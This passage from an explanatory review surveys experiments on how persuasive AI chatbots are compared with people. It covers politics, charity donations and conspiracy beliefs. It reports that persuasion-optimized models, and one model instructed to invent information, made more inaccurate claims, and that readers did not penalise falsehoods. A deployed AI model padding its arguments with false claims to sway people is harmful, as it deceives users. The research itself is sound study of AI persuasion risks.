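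To check whether the human average concealed a few exceptional persuaders, the researchers estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments, counting returning debaters twice. The highest of the 318 estimates, for a coached debater, was four points below the models' average effect. The method pulls extreme estimates towards the group's average, because a persuader with about 20 conversations can look exceptional by luck, but this also makes exceptional persuaders harder to detect. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly higher than the models' average, compared with about 16 expected by chance alone.

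The models led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Their lead was largest among people who disagreed with the position beforehand. It was 8.7 points for people a quarter of the way up the range of initial ratings and 3.7 points for those three quarters of the way up. In most of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These persuaders were no more persuasive than those who relied mainly on information.

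### Two figures for the lead over debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues give the models' lead over elite debaters as 4.6 points in one place and 6.0 in another. Both figures compare the models with the same 56 debaters, whose effect was about 8.3 points, but they use different averages for the models.

Pooled over the three experiments on attitudes, the models had an effect of about 12.9 points, which is 4.6 points above 8.3. In the experiment that included the debaters, the models had an effect of about 14.3 points, which is 6.0 points above 8.3. Some difference between the two model estimates is unsurprising, because the set of models changed from one experiment to the next.

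The 4.6 figure is useful for ranking the human groups because it compares each of them with the same average. The 6.0 figure compares debaters with the models they competed against at the time. It is the right baseline for the coached debaters' 4.1, which the team also measured within a single experiment. The like-for-like change after coaching is therefore from 6.0 to 4.1, and comparing 4.1 with 4.6 instead would make coaching seem to have barely narrowed the gap.

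### Coaching the debaters and slowing the model

The coaching tool let debaters read the instructions of the model that had beaten them and chat with it. It also showed them their own earlier transcripts, marked with how far each conversation had moved the persuadee, and what the model would have written in their place at any point. The 43 debaters who came back used the tool for two four-hour sessions and then argued the same issues again.

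The human persuaders' messages became 19% longer, and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so it may not have improved at all. The gap between them and the models narrowed by 1.9 points, so part of that change seems to have come from the models doing slightly worse in the second experiment.

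Coaching could do little to make debaters faster. Before coaching, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in less than a second. To test how much speed and length mattered, the team added a version of the model that wrote at a debater's pace and length.

Slowing the replies was easy, since the software could hold each message back for a time drawn at random around 92 seconds. Length was harder, because models follow instructions about word counts only loosely. So the researchers reset the requested length every day, according to how long the messages had been up to then:

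today's requested length = (debaters' average − p × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose the debaters' average is 51 words, half of the conversations are done and the model has averaged 57. For the remaining half, the model is asked for (51 − 0.5 × 57) ÷ 0.5 = 45 words, which would bring its overall average back to 51. In practice the slowed model ended up at 55 words, close to the coached debaters' 59.

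The slowed model and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unslowed model beat the slowed one by 4.2 points, so almost all of the model's lead over the best human group disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length.

The researchers attribute this to the number of claims a model can fit into a conversation, an idea the 2025 experiments had already supported. The unslowed model made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Persuadees rated the slowed model about 11.8 points lower on both the strength of its arguments and how much they felt they had learned, but only 6.8 points lower on how well it understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

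This is strong circumstantial evidence, but the team varied speed and length together and did not assign the number of claims at random. Longer, faster messages might work for other reasons, such as by leaving the reader less time to think of a reply. The researchers say they can't tell from their data whether each extra claim adds to the effect, whether a longer list is more likely to contain the argument that suits a given reader, or whether people treat a long list as a sign of a good case.

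Persuadees were barely more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

### Which comparison is fair

The comparison that leaves the model at full speed is the fair one for judging what happens when a campaign puts a chatbot on its website. Speed is part of what the system can do, and a campaign has no reason to make its chatbot wait a minute and a half before replying.

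The slowed comparison is more useful for judging whether models argue better than trained people when both write the same amount. They seem not to, at least against debaters who have had about 16 hours of paid preparation and coaching. This evidence doesn't show that the model is a superhuman arguer, because a good part of its lead comes from saying more in the time available.

Even the slowed model made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, but that was only 1.6 extra claims per conversation, which implies a total of about five. The slowed model made about 12 in messages of similar length, yet it was only as persuasive as they were. When the researchers included the slowed model in their analysis, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than a model making the same number of claims, though the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes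 zero. The debaters may have been doing something besides making claims that helped them persuade.

The earlier chatbot experiments are consistent with this. In Chen and colleagues' immigration study, the chatbot typically wrote 258 words in an entire conversation, fewer than the unslowed models in the expert-persuader experiments wrote in one reply. Its messages averaged around 52 words, about the same as the slowed model's, and it also tied with its human comparator. Differences in the model, the instructions and the human side could also explain the tie, so this evidence is only suggestive.

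Another reason to doubt that the unslowed result applies outside typed chat is that people speak faster than they type. A debater who writes 54 words in 95 seconds produces about 34 words a minute. Ordinary speech runs at around 150, so a person could say nearly 240 words in the same time, not far short of the model's 294. The experiment's software also prevented copying and pasting, to stop people from using AI-generated text, and did not let human persuaders type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker who sends political text messages, by contrast, can paste in prepared answers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed people down.

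It is not known whether speaking would close the gap. The same researchers cite earlier work that found video only slightly more persuasive than text, and found that adding attentive listening to video conversations did not help. They also note that their persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A friend or family doctor starts with trust that a debater or a model lacks in a first conversation.

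### Donations to a charity

People can change an attitude rating without giving up any money, so the team's last experiment measured donations. Persuadees had a conversation about Save the Children and could then give any part of a £1 study bonus to the charity. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

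Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked with the model gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 points more. The bonus was £1, so the model raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers did, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. It persuaded more people to give and obtained larger gifts from those who gave.

The headline result in the first version of the paper was that the model was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. The effects above give a ratio of 3.2, but that ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference in pence is therefore the better summary.

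The attitude results alone would not have predicted this, because in the petition experiments described earlier, the conversations that moved attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Here the researchers chose a strategy that had worked for getting people to act, and the model still did better than the human persuaders. The stakes were low, though, because people were giving away part of a £1 bonus they had just received. Canvassers who normally ask donors for their own money may have skills that this task did not require.

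### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all persuadees to a follow-up survey, and 2,782 people from the three attitude experiments rated the issues again. At least half of them had held their conversations ten or more months earlier.

Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3) and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4 (interval −1.1 to 1.9). The models' lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5, but the interval for the remaining lead, 0.5 to 2.4, excludes zero. The models kept 14% of their effect and the human persuaders kept 5%, but the remaining effects are so small that these percentages are too imprecise to show that the models' effect fades more slowly.

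The 1.9 points that remained make it less likely that persuadees had raised their ratings only to please the researchers, since they would be unlikely to remember to do so ten months later. Only some of the persuadees responded to the survey, but response rates were similar in the AI and human groups, and the models' advantage remained after the team corrected for nonresponse.

About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the team gave returning persuadees a new £1 bonus. The earlier conversations, whether with the model or with canvassers, had no detectable effect on how much they gave. A fading effect matters less to a charity than to a political campaign, because the charity keeps the first donation, while the campaign needs the new opinion to last until people vote.

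A campaign could try to make up for the decay by talking to people repeatedly, but it would have to get them to talk, whereas the researchers in these experiments paid participants to spend 14 minutes on a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a chatbot argued its case only when the topic came up in ordinary use, and this moved attitudes by just 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks.

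## What makes a chatbot persuasive in political conversations

The expert-persuader experiments suggest that much of the models' persuasiveness comes from how much they can say. But every model in the attitude experiments followed the same instruction to rely on facts and evidence, so those experiments can't show how much the instruction matters, or how much depends on the model's size, its training or what it knows about the person it is trying to persuade. The 2025 experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* varied all of these.

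### The 2025 experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants, or 76,977 in total (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, *Science*, 2025).

The experiments used 19 models and 707 political positions, balanced between left and right. Participants had to complete at least two turns of conversation and could continue for up to ten. The experiments randomly varied which model each participant talked to, what further training it had, which persuasion strategy it followed and whether it received information about the participant. This let the researchers estimate each feature's effect by comparing conversations with and without it.

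| Feature | Comparison | Persuasive effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (GPT-4o) | Chat against a 200-word message | 6.1 | 2.94 |
| Conversation (GPT-4.5) | Chat against a 200-word message | 6.9 | 3.60 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | March 2025 against August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.50 |
| Reward model, open models | With against without | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Information prompt | Against a basic prompt | 8.3 | 2.3 |
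| Ten times the computing power in training | Prediction from the fitted line | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Reward model, developers' own models | With against without | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Personalization | With against without | 8.5 | 0.43 |

Each gain comes from its own comparison, so adding them up would not give the effect of a chatbot that had every feature.

GPT-4o was 48% more persuasive in conversation than through a static message (a gain of 2.94 over an effect of 6.1), rather than the 41% that Hackenburg and colleagues report. By either figure, letting people reply increased the effect by roughly half.

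### Bigger models and better-trained models

The researchers measured a model's size by the computing power that went into its initial training, counted in arithmetic operations. Their 17 models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The fitted relation is

difference in effect = 1.59 × log₁₀(computing power of larger model ÷ computing power of smaller model)

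Multiplying computing power by ten adds 1.59 points (interval 1.07 to 2.13), and doubling it adds about half a point. In the single-message experiments, a curve that levels off fitted best. In the conversations, a flexible curve predicted the results no better than this formula, so there was no sign of levelling off within the range of models tested.

The slope is clearest, at 1.83 points (interval 1.42 to 2.25), among the open models, which the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way. It was 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85) among models post-trained by their own developers, meaning trained further to shape their behaviour. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.76 points, larger than GPT-4.5's 10.51 and Grok 3's 9.05, although those models probably took about five and twelve times as much computing power to train, respectively.

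The March version also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.50 points in a direct comparison, while the fitted line predicts a gain of only 3.19 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that post-training matters more than size among frontier models. That is the most natural reading, but it relies on outside estimates that the two versions are the same size, and OpenAI has not said what it changed between them.

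### Choosing the best of several replies

To study post-training, the researchers trained models themselves, specifically to persuade. In one method, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points to its persuasive effect, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

The other method leaves the chatbot unchanged and adds a second model, called a reward model. The reward model learned to predict how persuasive a reply would be at any point in a conversation, using 56,283 earlier conversations in which the researchers knew how far the persuadee's rating had moved. In the new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the persuadee saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

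This added 2.32 points to the open models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An organisation without a large budget could therefore have a chatbot about as persuasive as a leading company's product from the year before.

For models that already had their developers' post-training, the average gain was only 0.63 points, and in the second experiment there was none. Choosing among drafts helps only if the drafts differ, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were more uniform. They also think their method understates what a reward model could do, because the replies it chose from all followed the same persuasion strategy. A version that could switch strategy mid-conversation would have more to choose from.

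A newer and much smaller study found nearly the reverse. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave 835 Americans single texts on ten political issues. Some read texts by a small Llama model trained on conspiracy websites. Others read texts by the same model after it was also trained on a collection of persuasive arguments, or after a further stage, preference optimization, which trained it on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments. Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy-trained model. Preference optimization added only 0.03.

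There are several reasons not to put much weight on this reversal. With about 167 readers in each of the five groups, the margin of error on either figure is about 0.2 standard deviations, so preference optimization may still have had a modest benefit. The conspiracy-trained model may also have been easy to improve on. The test doesn't seem to have been very sensitive, since GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text, whereas GPT-4 messages had moved readers by several points in Hackenburg and Margetts's earlier experiment. Dalmiere and colleagues also used preferences to change the model itself, while the 2025 experiments used them in a reward model that filtered what the chatbot wrote.

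### What the models did with personal information

Each chatbot in the 2025 experiments followed one of eight sets of instructions. The most basic set told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling chatbots to supply facts and evidence worked best, and the next-best instructions beat the basic ones by 1.37 points. Two techniques that have worked for human canvassers did worse than the basic instructions. Moral reframing ties a policy to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's views at length before arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these techniques may suit people better than machines, for instance if listeners think a machine has no real empathy.

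Personalization added the least. The simplest method gave the chatbot the person's first rating and their short written explanation of it. Two more elaborate methods also used details such as age, party and political knowledge, and included the personal information when training the chatbot or the reward model. None of the methods added more than one point, and the average gain was 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64).

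This looks very different from Salvi's debate study, where GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds than a human opponent of winning greater agreement. But that figure includes any advantage GPT-4 had over humans even without the information. The corrected estimate for the effect of the information alone was 48.7%, with an interval that included zero.

Both results can be expressed as how often the personalized version wins a comparison, leaving out ties. In the debate study, its odds were 48.7% higher, which corresponds to winning 59.8% of comparisons, with an interval from 49.3% to 69.5%. In the 2025 experiments, the gain of 0.43 points is about 0.02 standard deviations if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the invented town. If ratings also follow a bell curve, the personalized version wins about 50.6% of comparisons. This conversion is rough,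 but 50.6% falls inside the debate study's interval, so the results don't contradict each other. With 900 participants, the debate study could not distinguish a tiny benefit from a large one, while the 2025 experiments were big enough to show that the benefit was tiny, at least under their conditions.

Tailoring may have had only a small effect because the same arguments work on most people, as Hackenburg and Margetts suggested for single messages. This explanation is likelier than a lack of information, because the 2025 chatbots received people's demographic details and their own reasons for their opinions. Tailoring can only help if different people respond to different messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as evidence that such differences are small in politics. The effect could be larger for a system that has talked with someone every day for a year and knows their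 worries and habits, which the experiments didn't test.

### Why facts work

The information prompt was more persuasive than every other strategy, so the researchers measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 such claims from more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87).

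Strategies that led models to make more claims also changed people's attitudes more. The correlation across the eight strategies was 0.77, and each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of attitude change (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across all conditions in the three experiments, claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect, and for 75% among the developers' models.

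Hackenburg's team later found the same pattern when models faced expert human persuaders. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. Human persuaders who made more claims also did better, although models can produce claims much faster than people.

The information prompt's result also counts against the common view that, in politics, people dismiss facts that threaten their party's position and can be persuaded only by stories or appeals to identity. If that were right, the information prompt should have been among the weakest of the eight.

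But claim density can't be the whole explanation. The correlation across strategies has a very wide interval, from 0.09 to 0.99. The researchers also randomized the strategies rather than the number of claims, and a strategy changes much about a conversation besides how many facts it contains.

The reward model led the open models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points a claim, that should have added about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32 points. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something else about the chosen replies. They may have answered the persuadee's objections better or made more relevant claims, but counting claims can't show which.

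### What happened to accuracy

The researchers also had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and they counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate. Among the open models with identical training, the larger ones were more accurate. Accuracy varied much more among the developers' models. Over 30% of GPT-4.5's claims in the second experiment were inaccurate, about the same share as for the small Llama model. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years before GPT-4.5, was about 13 percentage points more accurate.

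Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. With the information prompt, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. The newer GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Training on successful conversations, which had not made models more persuasive, raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points.

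The evidence suggests that lies are no more persuasive than the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information. It made more inaccurate claims than the version with the ordinary information prompt, but its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. In a second check, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive.

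"It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The falsehoods are probably a by-product of how many claims the model makes. A model that has to keep producing facts in favour of one side will use the solid ones first, then turn to claims that are doubtful or wrong.

Readers don't seem to penalise the model for inaccurate claims. In the expert-persuader experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and the people being persuaded felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. A model can therefore pad its case with errors without becoming less persuasive, and only the people who train, instruct and supervise it can prevent this. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the right comparison is with what people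 would otherwise have heard, since much ordinary political campaigning is selective or misleading too.

The two fact-checkers' scores agreed well with the automatic accuracy ratings (a correlation of 0.84), but all 198 messages they checked came from the older version of GPT-4o. Nobody made the same check on messages from GPT-4.5 or the newer GPT-4o, the models with the largest falls in accuracy.

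To see what a determined campaign might achieve, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose combination of features it predicted would be most persuasive. They made each prediction from data that excluded that conversation, so that a lucky result would not get a conversation picked.

| | Average conversation | 500 conversations with the strongest combinations |
|---|---|---|
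| Persuasive effect, all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Persuasive effect, initial opponents | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and nearly seven in one of the strongest. Of these models, only the one version of Llama had been told to mislead.

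### Voters in three countries

The 2025 experiments covered 707 policy positions, and many people have no firm opinion on policies such as the rules for public-sector pay. Most have thought more about whom to vote for. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots during real election campaigns. Rand and Hause Lin worked on both projects, and the results came out at about the same time.

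Lin and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments. Three were about national elections, one in the United States in 2024 and the others in Canada and Poland in 2025. The fourth was about a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In the election experiments, they randomly assigned each participant to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations lasted three to five rounds, and participants knew that the model would try to persuade them.

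In all three countries, people moved towards the candidate the model supported. In the United States, models arguing for Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's supporters towards him, and models arguing for Harris moved Trump's supporters towards her. The Polish and Canadian experiments showed the same pattern. The effects were larger than those usually found for video advertisements. Political advertisements tend to move people very little, but the comparison matters to a campaign deciding how to spend its money.

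About a third of the persuasive effect remained more than a month later, according to notes on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. That is close to the 36% to 42% that remained one month after conversations with GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments. A much smaller share remained after five to ten months in the expert-persuader experiments, which suggests that the effect keeps shrinking.

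The voter study also found that facts about policy were more persuasive than arguments about a candidate's personality, which agrees with the 2025 experiments. Nature Asia (2025) reports that in all three countries, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for the other candidate, even though the researchers had told all the models to be truthful.

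Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary *Nature* published with the study, attribute the gap to imbalances in what the models "know". This is plausible, since models learn their facts from what people have written, and the writing on one side may contain more errors or more claims that fact-checkers dispute. But the finding describes how these models argued, and it doesn't show that every case for a right-wing candidate must rest on weaker facts. A human advocate for the same candidate might have chosen different arguments.

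Two campaigns could therefore give the same chatbot the same honest instructions and still mislead voters to different degrees. According to Nature Asia, participants knew the model's purpose, so it is unclear how far the effects would carry over to real campaigns.

### Arguing with a machine

The explanations so far concern what the model writes, but people may also behave differently when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on this question that Tomaino ran with S. Jung. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. The researchers told some of them that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all of the replies and always argued against the participant's first opinion.

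People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many thought it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino argues that people see little point in trying to persuade something they think can't change its mind, so they don't rehearse the arguments that would have protected their own view.

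Only the label differed between the two groups, so comparing them is a fair test of its effect. Any drift of opinions towards the middle would occur in both groups. The explanation is less certain than the effect because the researchers did not control how much people argued. People who already find a partner convincing will also argue less, so less arguing may be partly a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

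Chen and colleagues found no such difference in their immigration experiment. The topics may explain this, since people who care about immigration may defend their position against anyone, while few will argue hard about a morning run. If so, Tomaino's effect matters most for everyday choices such as what to buy or where to travel, which he considers important.

By contrast, Orchinik and Rand's warning, which told people what the model might be trying to do, roughly halved attitude change. Tomaino's participants learned only whether their partner was an AI. Labeling a chatbot as AI may therefore make people less wary unless they are also told what it is trying to do.

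Long, fast replies may also weaken people's resistance by leaving them little time to think of an answer. But psychologists generally find that opinions formed without much scrutiny fade sooner, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not find in their follow-up survey that the models' effects faded faster than the human persuaders'.

### When the aim is to get people to act

All these results concern what people say they think or intend. The expert-persuader team also measured donations, partly because Hackenburg and colleagues had found almost no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour in the petition experiments for *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*.

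Those experiments had 14,779 participants in the United Kingdom and used eight real petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation. In the first experiment, participants who had talked with a persuasive model were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with the organisation behind the petition instead of switching it to another charity.

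The information prompt changed attitudes more than any other strategy, but it was no better at getting people to sign the petition. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, versus 0.07 for other prompts, but it raised signing by 12 percentage points, versus 13 for the others. In the second experiment, the team compared eight strategies.

| Strategy | Increase in petition signing (percentage points) |
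|---|---|
| A mixture of all the others, at the model's discretion | 23.7 |
| Helping people plan how and when to act | 21.2 |
| Building up from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The other four strategies were in between. Participants' reports fit this pattern. In the first experiment, attitudes changed most in the conditions where participants said they had learned most (a correlation of 0.87), but reported learning had no clear relation to signing (−0.15).

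The correlations compare strategies and models, not individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. The eight strategies also differed by only 7.5 percentage points in their effect on signing, which makes any relation with attitudes harder to detect.

The researchers suggest that persuading people and mobilizing them are different tasks. In an exploratory analysis, the conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signatures came mostly from people who had. New facts can move someone who is undecided or opposed, but a supporter who hasn't signed may only need to be asked and told clearly what to do next.

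## Conversations that weaken or strengthen conspiracy beliefs

Conspiracy theories explain events as the secret work of powerful people. They allow a closer test of whether models are better at leading people towards the truth than away from it, because the evidence against many popular ones, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landing, is overwhelming. The political experiments can't show this, since two people can disagree about a carbon tax without either being wrong about the facts.

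Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who also worked on the political experiments, first tested whether a model could argue people out of conspiracy beliefs (debunking). Two years later, they and other colleagues tested whether it could argue people into them, which they call bunking.

### Believers who argued with GPT-4 Turbo

Psychologists have often held that conspiracy beliefs meet emotional or social needs and therefore persist despite contrary evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier corrections had failed because the evidence was too weak or too general to answer what a particular believer thought. A language model can respond to each person's own version of the theory.

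The team ran two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed conspiracy theories. Each participant described a theory and the evidence for it, and a model condensed the description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The treatment group then argued for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which the team had instructed to change their minds. The control group talked with a model about something unrelated. Everyone then rated their statement again.

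Belief fell by about 20% and was still that much lower two months later. The 20% is relative to the starting rating, so someone who began at 80 would drop 16 points. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell slightly.

*Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, a Slovene magazine article for general readers by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, reports that the conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average and that about a quarter of participants no longer believed their theory afterwards. People who think the US government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001 often point out that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. In the article's example, the chatbot agrees, then explains that the fuel burns hot enough to reduce the steel's strength by more than half, which is enough to bring a tower down.

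According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of GPT-4 Turbo's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false. In the political experiments, the chatbots that relied most on factual claims got many of them wrong. Debunking is easier because most of the evidence supports the debunker, so it has less need for doubtful claims.

The persistence is also unusual, since the effect of the political conversations had shrunk by more than half after a month. A belief about a past event may be easier to change for good because someone who has learned why the towers fell doesn't need to hear it again, whereas people keep hearing new arguments about politics. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

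### The expression of concern

In 2026 *Science* attached an editorial expression of concern to the article, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while the journal looks into it. Someone had alerted the researchers that outsiders could not easily reproduce some of the published numbers from the public dataset.

Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* summarises the two faults that the researchers then found. The analysis code did not consistently apply the article's stated rules for screening out participants, and an error in merging code had added rows to the public dataset that did not belong there. The researchers gave *Science* a corrected analysis that started again from the raw data. They reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating the analysis when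 the notice appeared.

In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Retraction Watch quotes Costello as saying, "None of the findings or conclusions will change as a result of this process." He declined to give more detail during the review.

On 29 September 2026, the researchers added a correction to the study's data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected samples contain 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The total of 2,094 is 96 fewer than the article reported, and 2,044 of these people rated their beliefs both before and after the conversation. The archive's summary still gives a reduction in conspiracy belief of about 20%. A companion archive holds the code, corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials, so anyone can now rerun the analysis.

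A corrected analysis of the same data can't show whether the effect would recur in new people. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who was not an author, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Such replications are stronger support than a reanalysis, but this account comes from a news article that gives no sample sizes or effects. Nyhan also argued that journals should rerun authors' code and data before accepting a paper, which might well have caught these errors.

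Costello's team has also repeated the experiment with new participants. The errors in the 2024 dataset can't have affected those results, but a team that replicates its own work may repeat its design mistakes.

### Facts, rapport and the machine's reputation

Unlike ordinary corrections, the 2024 conversations contained a lot of evidence, they were polite and personal, and participants believed they were talking to a neutral AI system. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed one of these features at a time to find out which mattered.

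The first experiment had 1,290 participants who believed a conspiracy theory. The standard conversation lowered belief from 80.5 to 69.6, a drop of 10.9 points. Seven other groups each had a conversation that differed from the standard one in a single way.

| Version of the conversation | Drop in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Told to keep replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Participants rated a statement without their own evidence in it | 13.3 |
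| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants gave their first rating earlier | 10.3 |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version, the one without facts, was clearly weaker. In it, the model told stories and asked participants to think about the people affected, such as the victims and first responders of 11 September. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

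The instruction removed reasoning, sources and precision together, so "facts" here means all three. The experiment could also detect only differences of at least six or seven points between a changed version and the standard one, so a friendly tone might still add a point or two.

The short replies used half as many words and cut the claims per conversation from 26.2 to 17.7, but the effect did not shrink. This complicates the idea from the political experiments that claim density drives persuasion. When a person believes one specific thing for stated reasons, a few facts that answer those reasons may persuade as well as a long list.

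Warning people had little effect either, unlike Orchinik and Rand's stronger warning before political conversations. Someone who knows that a chatbot is meant to change her mind can still find that its facts are accurate.

The second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer GPT-5.2, included a control group that had an unrelated chat. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 in the control group. Among people who began on the "true" side of the scale, 23.1% ended on the "false" side after the conversation, compared with 1.5% in the control group. A third group read a single message the model wrote in response to their own account. The message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%), so most of the effect doesn't depend on the back-and-forth.

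More people quit in the standard conversation group (5.1%) than in the single-message group (0.8%) or the control group (2.4%). When the researchers counted everyone who quit as having no change in belief, the conversation's advantage over the control group was still 12.5 points.

People might also have deferred to the machine because they thought it knew more or had no agenda. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 participants who held either a conspiracy belief or another belief that lacked good evidence. The team told some participants that they were talking with a human expert, and belief fell by a comparable amount among them and among those who thought they were talking with a machine.

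Trust in AI still mattered somewhat. *Just the Facts* pooled three experiments and found that the effect grew by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust. The effect was still 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, so it didn't depend on high trust.

Chatbots may also be able to weaken conspiracy beliefs without presenting counter-evidence. A separate team, Enders, Klofstad and colleagues, built a "street epistemologist" chatbot that prompted believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory, and believers held their theories with less conviction after talking with it. The model in *Just the Facts* had no such method when it couldn't use facts, so its weak result doesn't show that every approach without counter-evidence must fail.

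### Theories about events that have just happened

Most of these theories are old, and investigators and journalists have spent decades answering them. In the days after a shocking event, a model has much less information to draw on. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran one experiment within two weeks of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another about a week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments included 472 and 1,042 participants who held conspiracy beliefs, respectively.

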